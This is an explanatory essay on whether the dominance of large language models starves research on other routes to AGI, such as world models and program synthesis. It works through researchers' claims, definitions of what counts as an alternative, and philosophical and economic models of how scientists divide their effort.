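# Does the dominance of large language models starve research on other routes to AGI?

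## The claim that language models starve other research, and how to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, usually, gets further training from feedback and from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, LLMs have become the main technology companies hope to use to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorted the popular definitions of AGI and found no consensus. Some researchers believe that AGI will need a different kind of system, and that the LLM boom has taken the money, people and attention that might have produced one. Others think the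 boom has expanded the whole field so much that other approaches have gained too.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this complaint in *Francois Chollet*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2024. He said that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set progress towards AGI back by "probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. First, it had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their frontier research, which they had shared openly four years earlier. Second, it had set off a burst of hype, after which LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and new resources went to them instead of to everything else. Mike Knoop, who was launching a million-dollar prize with Chollet for solving puzzles that LLMs then did badly on, added that open publication had produced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs.

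Only the argument about hype concerns whether LLMs starve other research. Secrecy slows everyone, including LLM researchers, and a lab can stop publishing without drawing anyone away from another approach. Chollet also didn't explain how he arrived at his estimate of five to ten years, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate it.

Other prominent researchers have since made the same complaint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in November 2025 that scaling (making models and their training data ever bigger) had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone started to do the same thing, Calcalist reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, described a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that "does not leave much room for other approaches", according to DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*. LeCun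 also co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which suggests that shared tools and benchmarks give the leading design momentum, and that the field then settles on a design that beats similar ones while better but very different designs go unexplored. The paper asserts, without offering evidence, that progress is fastest when people explore a greater diversity of solutions. All three men had a rival approach to promote when they spoke, though that doesn't make them wrong.

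*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, takes the opposing view. It argues that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unmatched in any other science. It also argues that a lab betting on a new approach in 2030 could give it enormous computing power almost at once. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, which the labs have now done. Such quick access to computing power would be a spillover, a benefit that work on one approach gives to another.

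The essay concedes, though, that the leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stalls, it says, the labs will try the proposals they already have. Chollet could agree that the labs won't take the risk while scaling works. The remaining dispute is whether anyone is doing enough early work to have good proposals ready when the labs want them.

Whether LLMs can reach AGI is a separate question from whether they starve other research. DT Next reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that today's technologies offer no path to true intelligence, but also calls LeCun's newer methods unproven. Someone could hold both opinions and still think those methods get as much funding as they deserve.

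### The other routes

A learned world model takes the state of the world at one moment and an action that somebody might take, and predicts the state that follows, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions*. A program can use such a model to plan, by searching for actions that lead to a target state. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of individual pixels, because much of the detail in a video is impossible to predict. Other people use the term differently. Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up World Labs works on world models, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, found that its meaning depends on what the speaker hopes to build, from robots to interactive video games.

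Reinforcement learning from experience means letting a system act, see the results and collect rewards. The difficulty is working out which actions deserve credit for a reward. A program that plays Go learns whether it won only at the end of a game, so the training method has to work backwards and estimate which moves helped. Google's AlphaZero learned this way. Proponents of this route to AGI think a system should get most of its knowledge from its own trials, whereas an LLM gets it from human writing.

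Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which a system learns a short program by trying combinations of a fixed set of operations until one reproduces the examples. One or two examples can be enough, whereas a neural network needs a dense sample of the cases it will handle. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer, so Chollet wants to use neural networks to guide which branches the search tries.

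Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules of logic. Ben Goertzel, a long-standing advocate of AGI research, is working on a mathematical framework to connect neural networks, logic engines and programs that evolve by selection, according to TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?*. Brain-inspired systems borrow more from neuroscience than ordinary neural networks do. They may use artificial cells that signal in timed pulses, or connections that adjust using only the activity around them. The artificial neuron in ordinary networks is also an idea borrowed from the brain, as Sutskever pointed out to Patel.

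These approaches overlap a good deal. Dreamer 4, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as an example of the world models they favour, trains an agent by reinforcement learning inside the model.

### Share and amount

It is easy for the two camps to talk past each other, with one side quoting shares and the other quoting amounts. A line of arithmetic connects them:

absolute effort on alternatives = total effort × (1 − LLM share)

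"Effort" here can mean papers, people, money or computing power. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 40% (400 people) work outside LLMs. Some years later, the field has 5,000 researchers, and 10% (500 people) work outside LLMs. The share has fallen by three quarters while the number of people has risen by a quarter, so both those who say LLMs starve other research and those who deny it could cite this field as proof.

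The amount would have fallen if the outside share had dropped below 8%, since 8% of 5,000 is the original 400. More generally, the amount rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the outside share shrinks by. Here the total grew by a factor of five while the share shrank by a factor of four.

Chollet's own numbers suggest that work outside LLMs hasn't shrunk. In the same interview, Chollet said that there were "like a thousand times fewer people" doing AI in 2015 or 2016. If the thousand is taken literally, which Chollet surely didn't intend, and nobody worked on LLMs in those years, then the amount of work outside LLMs has fallen only if fewer than one AI researcher in a thousand now does any, which seems very unlikely.

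Chollet argued, however, that progress used to be faster because people explored more directions, and a headcount doesn't measure that. Five hundred people working on one alternative may explore fewer directions than four hundred spread over ten. Testing his claim therefore requires a measure of thematic diversity, which captures how evenly research is spread over topics and how different those topics are.

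The answer also depends on whether we measure each approach's share of researchers or of computing power. Training LLMs takes a great deal of computing power, so their share of it is probably well above their share of researchers. An alternative approach could gain researchers for years while its share of computing power shrank to almost nothing.

We can ask whether the share of research effort outside LLMs has fallen, whether the amount of that effort has fallen, and whether the amount is lower than it would have been if LLMs had never taken off. Only the last question tests causation, which the word "starve" implies.

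The invented field shows why. The number of people working on alternatives rose from 400 to 500. Suppose that without LLMs, 40% of the field would still have worked on alternatives. If the field would have grown to 1,500 researchers, 600 would have worked on alternatives, so LLMs reduced that number by 100. If it would have reached only 1,100, the number would have been 440, so LLMs added 60. The dividing line is a field of 1,250. The observed headcounts are the same in both cases. A fall in the number wouldn't settle the matter either, because researchers also leave approaches that have stopped producing results.

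Economists say that one activity crowds out another when growth in the first causes a fall in the second. By this definition, language models crowd out research on other routes to AGI if there is less of that research than there would have been had language models not become dominant, whether or not the total has grown.

When Chollet complains that new resources are going to LLMs "instead of everything else they could be going to", he assumes that the resources would exist without LLMs. For money, this is doubtful. O'Brien writes that investors are committing trillions of dollars to developers like Anthropic and OpenAI because they expect chatbots to generate earnings. It is hard to imagine much of that money going to program synthesis without ChatGPT. But a student who started a doctorate on LLMs in 2023 would probably have started one anyway, quite possibly in another branch of AI. Crowding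 out is therefore more plausible for talent and attention than for capital.

The claim is most plausible within a single organisation, where managers divide a budget. The world-model project at Meta had the backing of the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but in 2025 the company's AI organisation turned to catching up on LLMs, which was part of why LeCun left, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. LeCun is not a neutral source, but even in LeCun's account, work on world models did not shrink, because LeCun founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to continue it. Researchers also move from LLMs to world models. O'Brien describes Louis Castricato, who was in an eighth year of studying LLMs, decided that the fundamental research was over, and quit a university post-graduate career to start a world-model company. The LLM boom may have delayed Castricato's switch,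 or it may have provided the training and money for it, and one anecdote is not enough to tell which.

Nobody can observe how research would have developed since 2022 without ChatGPT, so the evidence has to be indirect. It can come from models of how researchers choose their problems, experiments on groups, and comparisons between fields affected by a boom and fields that weren't.

### What counts as an alternative

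None of these sums can start until somebody decides which work is LLM work, and the border is badly blurred.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify, because it is both one of the rival routes described above and a standard stage in making an LLM. In the version that uses human feedback, the model produces many answers, people rate them, and training raises the odds of the answers they liked. For computer programs and mathematical proofs, a machine can check the answers instead. A researcher who improves that procedure could be counted as working on LLMs or on a rival route. The choice matters because much of the variety among the big labs is now in reinforcement learning. Sutskever told Patel that models are nearly all alike after their initial training on text, and that differences start to emerge in the reinforcement learning afterwards.

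State space models raise a different difficulty, because one that learns to predict text is still an LLM by the definition given at the start, even though its design differs substantially from a transformer's. A transformer compares each word with the other words in its context, while a state space model reads the text in order and keeps a compressed summary of what it has read.

Hybrid systems are hard to classify. LeCun says that systems in which an LLM generates many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, a good part of the LLM industry already builds systems that are not pure LLMs. Jack Cole's entry for the Chollet puzzles was a small language model that retrained itself on every new puzzle. It scored 35%, among the best results at the time. Chollet says that without the retraining such a model gets 1 or 2%, so the result could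 count as a success for LLMs or for the retraining they lacked.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, Goertzel says the real choice is between a hybrid with LLMs as the hub and one with something else as the hub and perhaps some LLMs in support. Astral Codex Ten's essay draws AI methods as an evolutionary tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017, and frames the question as how recent a common ancestor AGI and today's LLMs will share. LeCun would keep deep learning but branch off before the LLM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something from outside it.

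Three definitions of "alternative" follow from this. The strict definition excludes any system that contains an LLM. The middle definition allows an LLM as long as something else is the central component. The loose definition includes any serious departure from the standard approach, in which a transformer learns to predict text and then learns from human ratings.

| Line of research | Strict | Middle | Loose |
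|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA world model trained on video | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, as in AlphaZero | yes | yes | yes |
| Program search that takes suggestions from an LLM | no | yes | yes |
| LLM that retrains itself on each new puzzle | no | no | yes |
| State space model trained to predict text | no | no | yes |
| Reinforcement learning to improve an LLM's mathematics | no | no | yes |
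| Bigger transformer, standard recipe | no | no | no |

The middle definition fits the dispute best. The strict one would exclude Chollet's own research programme if an LLM guided its search, and the loose one includes work that the critics don't regard as an alternative to LLMs.

The choice of definition can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the 500 people in the invented field of 5,000 are those who meet the middle definition, and another 1,000 use reinforcement learning to improve LLMs. The loose definition counts all 1,500 as working on alternatives, which raises the alternatives' share from 10% to 30% without anyone changing jobs.

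All three definitions also require that the work be aimed at AGI, and most AI research outside LLMs never was. A network that detects tumours in X-rays contains no language model, but it isn't another route to AGI, and counting it would make the alternatives look better supported than they are.

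## Philosophers' models of how scientists divide their work

Even if language models have drawn researchers away from other routes to AGI, the field is worse off only if it would have done better with more people on those routes. Since 1990, philosophers of science have studied how scientists should divide their work among competing approaches, first with small mathematical models and later with computer simulations. None of the models discussed here is about AI, but they show when a community should keep people on an approach that looks worse, and whether scientists will do so if nobody directs them.

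Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray photographs, or they can build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses X-rays. But only the toy models could have revealed this particular structure, so the chemists have not found it. They chose badly as a group even though each chemist's choice was sensible.

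Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher allows that du Toit may have been irrational to do so, but thinks geology benefited.

### Splitting a field between two methods

In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on the number of people, n, who work on it:

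chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

The cap, p, is the chance that the method would work given unlimited effort. The other constant, k, measures how quickly the chance of success rises toward p as researchers join. Each new researcher adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the two methods can work, so the community's overall chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

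Suppose the favourite has a cap of 0.6 and its rival a cap of 0.3, with k at 0.05 and 100 researchers to share out. If all of them join the favourite, the community's chance is 0.60. But the hundredth recruit raises that chance by only 0.0002. The same person working alone on the rival would add 0.015, about 70 times as much. People should therefore move across until one more recruit would add the same on either side, which happens at

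n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the size of the field, n is the number of people on the favourite, and p₁ and p₂ are the caps of the favourite and the rival. With these numbers the best split is about 57 to 43, and the chance of success rises to 0.83.

If research is ten times less productive, with k at 0.005, a hundred people make so little headway on the favourite that the last of them still adds more there than a first recruit would add to the rival. The best allocation puts everyone on the favourite, for a 0.24 chance of success. Dividing the field improves the chance of success only when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, which at this level of productivity takes at least 139 researchers. A field of 1,000 should put 569 on the favourite and 431 on the rival. A larger or more productive field therefore has more to gain from diversity.

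The assumption that only one method can work suits research on a molecule better than research on AGI, which several routes might reach. Kitcher made this assumption to keep the algebra short. If the two methods' chances of success were independent, the best split in the first example would be about 63 to 37, and the chance of success would be 0.68. That is still higher than 0.60, but by a much smaller margin than under Kitcher's assumption.

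In Kitcher's formula, a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, not on their share of the field. With k at 0.05, 60 people realise 95% of a method's potential, whatever the size of the field. On this model, alternatives can flourish on a shrinking share of a growing total, as some people argue, as long as k stays the same. But k would fall if an approach needed expensive computing power that its researchers couldn't get, because each of them would achieve less.

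Kitcher then asked what selfish scientists would do. Suppose that a success brings a prize, and that everyone who worked on the winning method is equally likely to get it. A scientist's chance of the prize is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. If all 100 scientists work on the favourite, each has a chance of 0.006. The first to switch to the other method would have a chance of 0.015, so people start to switch. They stop when 72 are on the favourite and 28 on the other method. The community's chance of success is then 0.81, almost as high as with the split a wise planner would choose.

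| Caps | k | Researchers | Everyone on the favourite | Best split | Prize-seekers' split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.60 | 57 to 43 (0.83) | 72 to 28 (0.81) |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.24 | 100 to 0 (0.24) | 100 to 0 (0.24) |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 569 to 431 (0.83) | 721 to 279 (0.81) |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.89 | 79 to 21 (0.92) | 100 to 0 (0.89) |

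In the last row, the leading approach has kept succeeding until everyone puts its cap at 0.9 and the rival's at 0.05. The community should still keep 21 people on the rival. Prize-seekers would all work on the favourite, where each would have a 0.009 chance of the prize, because someone working alone on the rival would have a chance of only 0.002. With this k and this number of researchers, prize-seekers all join the favourite once its cap is about five times the rival's, but the community would gain from having at least one person on the rival until the ratio reached about 140.

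The gain in that last row is small, though, from 0.89 to 0.92. As a favourite becomes more certain, selfish researchers neglect its rivals more, but the neglect does less harm. That is reassuring if the field has judged the caps correctly. But if success at today's tasks is weak evidence about reaching AGI, as Chollet believes, the true caps might still be 0.6 and 0.3 while researchers behave as if they were 0.9 and 0.05. Crowding would then leave the field with 0.60 instead of 0.83.

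Some methods need a critical mass of people, below which they make almost no progress and above which they progress quickly. Kitcher found that greed may then fail to draw anyone to the less popular method. Suppose that the caps are 0.6 and 0.3 again, and that 30 people are enough to bring a method to its cap. If 100 people work on the favourite, each has a 0.006 chance of the prize, while someone who switched alone would have only a 0.001 chance. Nobody leaves, and the problem can get worse as the crowd grows. But if eight people moved together, each would do slightly better than by staying. Kitcher concluded that a little autocracy is useful, since a laboratory director who changes approach takes the graduate students along. A start-up that hires a whole team to work on world models might have the same effect.

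Nobody has measured the caps or k for any route to AGI. We also don't know whether the alternatives need a critical mass, or how big it would be, and the model's implications change completely depending on the answer.

### Credit for being first

Science usually gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost nothing to the runner-up, however close. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended this custom as a way of allocating scientists among research programmes. He argued that it works especially well where a second success adds little benefit to society. For example, once someone has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again benefits few people.

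A gentler reward scheme that Strevens used for comparison shows most clearly how incentives spread scientists across projects. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain that this scheme rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. An extra person adds little to a crowded project, so newcomers choose other projects. Giving the whole reward to the first finisher also spreads scientists out, but it sends more of them to the project with the higher cap. Strevens argued that this second scheme brings the community closer to the best split.

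Applied to AI, this reasoning is optimistic. As long as LLMs keep succeeding, many researchers will start working on them, but eventually a new doctoral student will see that the big laboratories are likely to reach any LLM result first, and will choose a less crowded topic. How well this works depends on what AI researchers are competing for. They can earn salaries and company shares without being first at anything, and the second company to build AGI might still make a fortune. Nobody has measured how much scientific credit matters relative to pay when AI researchers choose a topic.

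Muldoon and Weisberg raised a different objection, which also applies to Kitcher's model. In both models, every scientist knows how many colleagues are working on each project and what its true chance of success would be with any number of workers. They doubted that either assumption is realistic, and built a simulation to see whether this mattered.

Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface where distance stood for how readily two people communicate. There were two projects, equally valuable and equally likely to work in the end, but the harder one needed more people. When all the scientists could see each other, the model reproduced Strevens's result, and most of them worked on the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg then shortened the distance over which each scientist could see. Once each could see only about 37% of the surface, the majority switched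 to the easier project, because someone who sees only a few colleagues on that project thinks it is short of people. Below about 13%, nobody worked on the harder one.

False beliefs about difficulty did less damage. When Muldoon and Weisberg let the scientists in their model disagree about how hard the projects were, but kept the average opinion correct, between 1% and 7% ended up on the wrong project. The figure reached nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Too many scientists chose the easier project, except in a small community of 50, where too many chose the harder one.

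They also questioned what a "chance of success" could mean for a project that people will attempt only once. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, were never going to discover how reactions work, so their true chance was zero. On this view the caps express people's confidence, and there's no obvious reason for everyone to choose the same one. The same presumably applies to AGI, since a system built around an LLM either can lead to it or can't, and a cap of 0.6 describes somebody's confidence that it can.

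It is hard to say how far the objection applies to AI. Almost everyone in the field must know that LLM research is crowded, so AI researchers may have only a mild form of the short-sightedness in the simulation. But the leading companies keep much of their work secret, so outsiders can't count the people inside them who are working on other approaches.

Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examined several ways in which one research programme could end up with far too many scientists, even though rewards for being first would normally discourage this. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, pointed out that scientists need retraining to move from one method to another, so institutions have to plan for it. Retraining may be less of an obstacle in AI than in a field with specialised instruments, because most AI approaches use the same programming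 tools and similar mathematics. An LLM researcher could probably learn to train world models fairly quickly, although nobody has measured how long it takes.

These models treat a method's prospects as fixed. In practice an approach improves because the people who join it write software, teach students and find narrower problems to specialise in. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (De Langhe, 2014) describes an earlier model by two economists, William Brock and Steven Durlauf, in which a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. The same new evidence can then have a small or an enormous effect, depending on how many scientists have already adopted the theory, and the community can get locked in to the worse theory.

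De Langhe's own model sets this pull against the wish to do something new. The value of contributing to a theory is

value = (current adopters)^α ÷ (all contributions so far)

where α says how much people gain from working on the same thing. A brand-new theory always has a value of 1, and scientists are more likely to pick whatever has the higher value. An established theory attracts people while it is growing and loses them as the interesting questions run out. In the simulations, dominant theories rise and fall in a regular cycle.

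De Langhe kept the number of scientists constant, but the number of AI researchers has grown. If α is 1 and a theory has 100 adopters who each make one contribution per round, the value of another contribution falls to a tenth after ten rounds. If the number of adopters doubles every round instead, the value never falls below a half, because each round produces more than half of all the contributions made so far. So while growth lasts, it could keep researchers from getting bored and leaving the leading approach, even if that approach is no better than it would have been in a field of constant size. No one has estimated α for LLMs or for anything else in AI.

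### Searching a landscape

The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models choose from a short list of known methods. Much of the work outside LLMs is a search for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) offers a model closer to this. Its scientists explore a landscape in which each point is a way of doing research, and the point's height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using it. They have no map, so they find out how high a point is by going there.

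The model has three kinds of scientist. Loners search without regard to what others do. Followers are drawn to places where others have already found something. Mavericks also notice where others have been, but avoid those places. A community of followers did worse than a community of loners, so learning from colleagues was harmful when it meant copying them. Communities of mavericks far outperformed both. In mixed communities, a few mavericks also made the followers more productive.

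If LLMs are one hill in such a landscape, followers will keep climbing it as long as each step takes them higher. A higher hill nearby could remain unexplored, because followers go where others have already been. Chollet, Sutskever and LeCun give much the same account when they describe the whole field as doing one thing.

The model only weakly supports that story. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind its conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work benefits knowledge. Using a more general version of the landscape, they also came to doubt that scientists gain much from learning from each other when the landscape is complicated.

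Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected to the original model for nearly the opposite reason. If communities of mavericks always do best, everyone should be a maverick and there is no division of labour. Thoma attributed this result to implausible modelling choices. With different choices, a mixture usually helped, because some scientists pointed to promising areas and others explored them thoroughly. On this view, the thousands of people who refine LLMs would be a necessary part of the division of labour, and the dispute would be about how many researchers are needed to look for other promising approaches.

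Later work suggests that difficulty matters too. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen 2016) extended the landscape model and found that a mixture of search habits helped only if the problems were hard enough. *Better than Best* (Wu) found that groups can do better when each member copies a random colleague who is ahead than when each copies whoever is furthest ahead, because copying at random keeps more approaches going. AGI is surely a hard problem, which counts in favour of variety.

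Applying any of these models to AI requires knowing roughly what the landscape looks like, especially whether the LLM hill is separate from the others or joined to them by a ridge. If a system with a world model or a program search turns out to need an LLM inside it, then researchers who improve LLMs are already making progress toward that system. The shape of the landscape is unknown, and so is the proportion of mavericks in AI research, although a survey might help estimate that proportion.

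### How early bad luck can end a line of research

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled a different danger, that a community tries the better approach, gets discouraging results, and gives up. He published the model in 2007 and a fuller version in 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who choose between two drugs.

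The doctors all know that the old drug cures half of all patients. The new drug cures 50.1%, but they know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with whichever drug currently seems better. The doctors then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability given new evidence.

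The danger is that nobody prescribes a drug that looks inferior, so if everybody wrongly gives up on the new drug, no further evidence comes in to correct the mistake. Bad luck can easily cause this. The new drug cures on average one more patient in 1,000 than the old drug, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. If the first batches of results are poor and everybody hears about them, everybody goes back to the old drug.

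Zollman compared communities in which every doctor sees all the results with communities arranged in a ring, where each doctor hears only from two neighbours. The ring was slower to agree but more often right. Misleading results in one part of the ring take time to spread to the other side, where some doctors keep testing the better drug. In the 2010 version, doctors with extreme opinions had a similar effect, since a few batches of bad results didn't change their minds. Philosophers call this transient diversity, meaning that a community keeps testing several options long enough to judge them and then settles on one.

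In this model, the danger arises when the leading approach keeps succeeding, because its successes provide no evidence about the options researchers have dropped. They may all stay with it even if it isn't the best option, as long as it does better than they believe the others would. That belief may rest on a handful of tests from years ago.

Zollman illustrated the argument with peptic ulcers. Doctors once had two theories of what causes them, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people that found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuited to detecting the bacteria that mattered. On the usual telling, this widely read study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible, which won them a Nobel Prize.

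Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that the bacterial theory had already been nearly abandoned when Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. They add that other historical examples of a misleading result spreading too fast may be hard to find, mainly because when scientists reject a good theory too early, they usually reject it only in part and the field stays divided. They also find the usual account of Palmer's study implausible in itself, since a wide audience makes it more likely that someone will notice an error.

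Their account of what went wrong is closer to the dispute about LLMs than Zollman's is. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't repeat their results. Meanwhile surgeons had begun to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, which remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Psychological theories about stress also drew attention away from bacteria. If this is right, research on bacteria suffered in large part because the rival programme had something useful to offer patients. A treatment that relieves a disease can make the search for its cause look unnecessary, and a profitable chatbot could plausibly have the same effect on research into other kinds of AI.

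Rosenstock and colleagues had already tested the model itself. They varied the number of doctors from 4 to 100, the number of patients, and the difference between the drugs' cure rates, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times. The ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the advantage was under two percentage points when the better drug cured 51% of patients, and zero when it cured 52.5% or more. At 52.5%, the better drug cures 25 more patients per thousand, which is enough to notice despite chance variation. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average to agree. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

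So less communication helps only where learning is hard, in small groups with little data and options of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to advise people to share less data when data are scarce. They recommend having stubborn or curious scientists keep testing the unpopular option, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops it. In all the models they discussed, groups needed transient diversity. A few experiments with human groups have also found some benefit from sparser networks.

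Whether AI belongs among the hard cases depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one training run scored on a benchmark, researchers carry out enormous numbers of them and share the results within days, so the model gives no reason to worry about everyone reading the same papers. But if a trial is a serious attempt to take one approach all the way to AGI, it takes years and costs a lot of money, and there have been so few that researchers can hardly tell which of two approaches is better. The second definition seems closer to what the critics mean. Nobody has estimated how often such attempts succeed or how much the success rate differs between approaches, and it isn't clear how anyone could before the first success.

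In Zollman's model, a dropped option also can't come back into use, because neither drug in the simulations ever changes. But in AI, cheaper computing power or a new idea can give people a reason to try an old approach again.

### Keeping several approaches alive for long enough

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed the ways of keeping scientists working on alternatives that have succeeded in models of this kind. Many of them would be unwise to promote on purpose. Stubbornness works, and so does a mild tendency to trust evidence that fits what one already thinks. Distrust between groups can work, because it stops discouraging results from spreading. So can an injustice in which a dominant group ignores the findings of a marginal one, though the marginal group is the one that benefits, since it learns from everybody.

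LeCun, Chollet and Goertzel have each stuck to a minority view through years of LLM success. In philosophers' models of how scientists divide their work, a few such people can help the field more than their chance of being right would suggest.

In a model that Wu and O'Connor describe, academic scientists publish everything, while a small group in industry reads their publications and publishes nothing. The industry group more often ends up with the right theory. The academics have less evidence, so they spend longer on options that look poor, and the industry group learns from those results too. Chollet complained that the leading AI laboratories had slowed progress by becoming secretive. If the model fits AI, secrecy has slowed researchers outside those laboratories, but it may also be keeping some of them on other approaches for longer.

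Wu and O'Connor also discuss the drawbacks of diversity. People who test a worse option get worse results, which in medicine means sicker patients. If a community is too stubborn or too divided, it never agrees, and some of its members work on a failed idea permanently. Companies can also exploit an open question. Tobacco firms paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease. On this view, a permanent quota for each alternative to LLMs would be a mistake, because the purpose of testing several approaches is to eventually drop most of them.

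Wu and O'Connor prefer to have funding bodies coordinate how scientists divide their work. A funder could give most of its money to the favourite approach and a smaller share to unpopular ones, with long grants so that the laboratories pursuing them survive. When experts can't agree about which ideas are promising, the funder could reject the clearly bad proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. Wu and O'Connor think more exploration makes sense when getting the right answer matters more than getting one quickly. They also say that researchers who take on unpromising work deserve some compensation, because they are less likely to discover anything.

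A funder would still have to decide how large the small pot should be and when to close it. That would require some idea of the caps, k and how much each year of work reveals, and nobody has this for AGI. The funder would also need to control much of the money. Wu and O'Connor note that businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States, and when deciding what to fund, businesses consider expected sales, which none of these models includes.

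## Economic models of which technologies get researched

In the philosophers' models, scientists want to be right or to get credit, whereas economists who study innovation usually assume that researchers want revenue. Several of the economists' models imply that the highest-earning research isn't what does society the most good, and that too much research goes into the technology people are already buying.

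### Inventing for a market that doesn't exist yet

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) uses cars as an example. Until the 2000s, nearly all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, although it was widely recognised that vehicles using other energy sources would one day have a large market.

His simplest model has two periods and two technologies. People can buy the active technology now but not yet the dormant one. A researcher splits one unit of time between them. Spending time x on a technology gives a chance h(x) of improving it, and each extra bit of time raises that chance by less. An improvement multiplies the technology's quality by 1 + λ.

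An improvement to the active technology earns money at once, while an improvement to the dormant one can earn money only later. Before the second period, the dormant technology replaces the active one with probability p. Separately, with probability v, somebody else builds a better version of the researcher's invention. Society then gets a product that is better by another factor of 1 + λ, but the original researcher earns nothing more.

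So work on the active technology pays in the first period for certain, and again in the second if the technology is still in use and nobody has overtaken the invention. Work on the dormant technology pays only if that technology takes over and nobody has overtaken the invention. The researcher does best when a little more time would earn the same on either side:

h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v)

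Here x is the time spent on the active technology and h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. A planner who cares about the total value of output also counts the later improvements that other people make:

h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x) × [p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)]

Suppose h(x) is the square root of x, and p, v and λ are all 0.5. The researcher's brackets come to 1.25 for the active technology and 0.25 for the dormant one. With a square root, the ratio of the times is the square of the ratio of the brackets, so the researcher spends 0.04 hours on the dormant technology for every hour on the active one, or 3.8% of the total. The planner's brackets come to 1.625 and 0.625, so the planner spends 12.9% of the total on the dormant technology.

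The gap comes entirely from v. If nobody could overtake an invention, the researcher and the planner would both choose 10%. As v rises, the researcher loses interest in the dormant technology, because someone else will probably have a better version by the time it sells. The planner becomes more interested, because those better versions build on the early work.

### Adding a boom to the model

Acemoglu's example has a single researcher, so total effort can't grow. The following calculation, which is not in Acemoglu's paper, lets it grow. If a boom multiplied total effort by more than about 3.4, the dormant technology's 3.8% of the new total would be more work than the 12.9% of the old total that an ideal planner would have given it, even though researchers would still neglect it.

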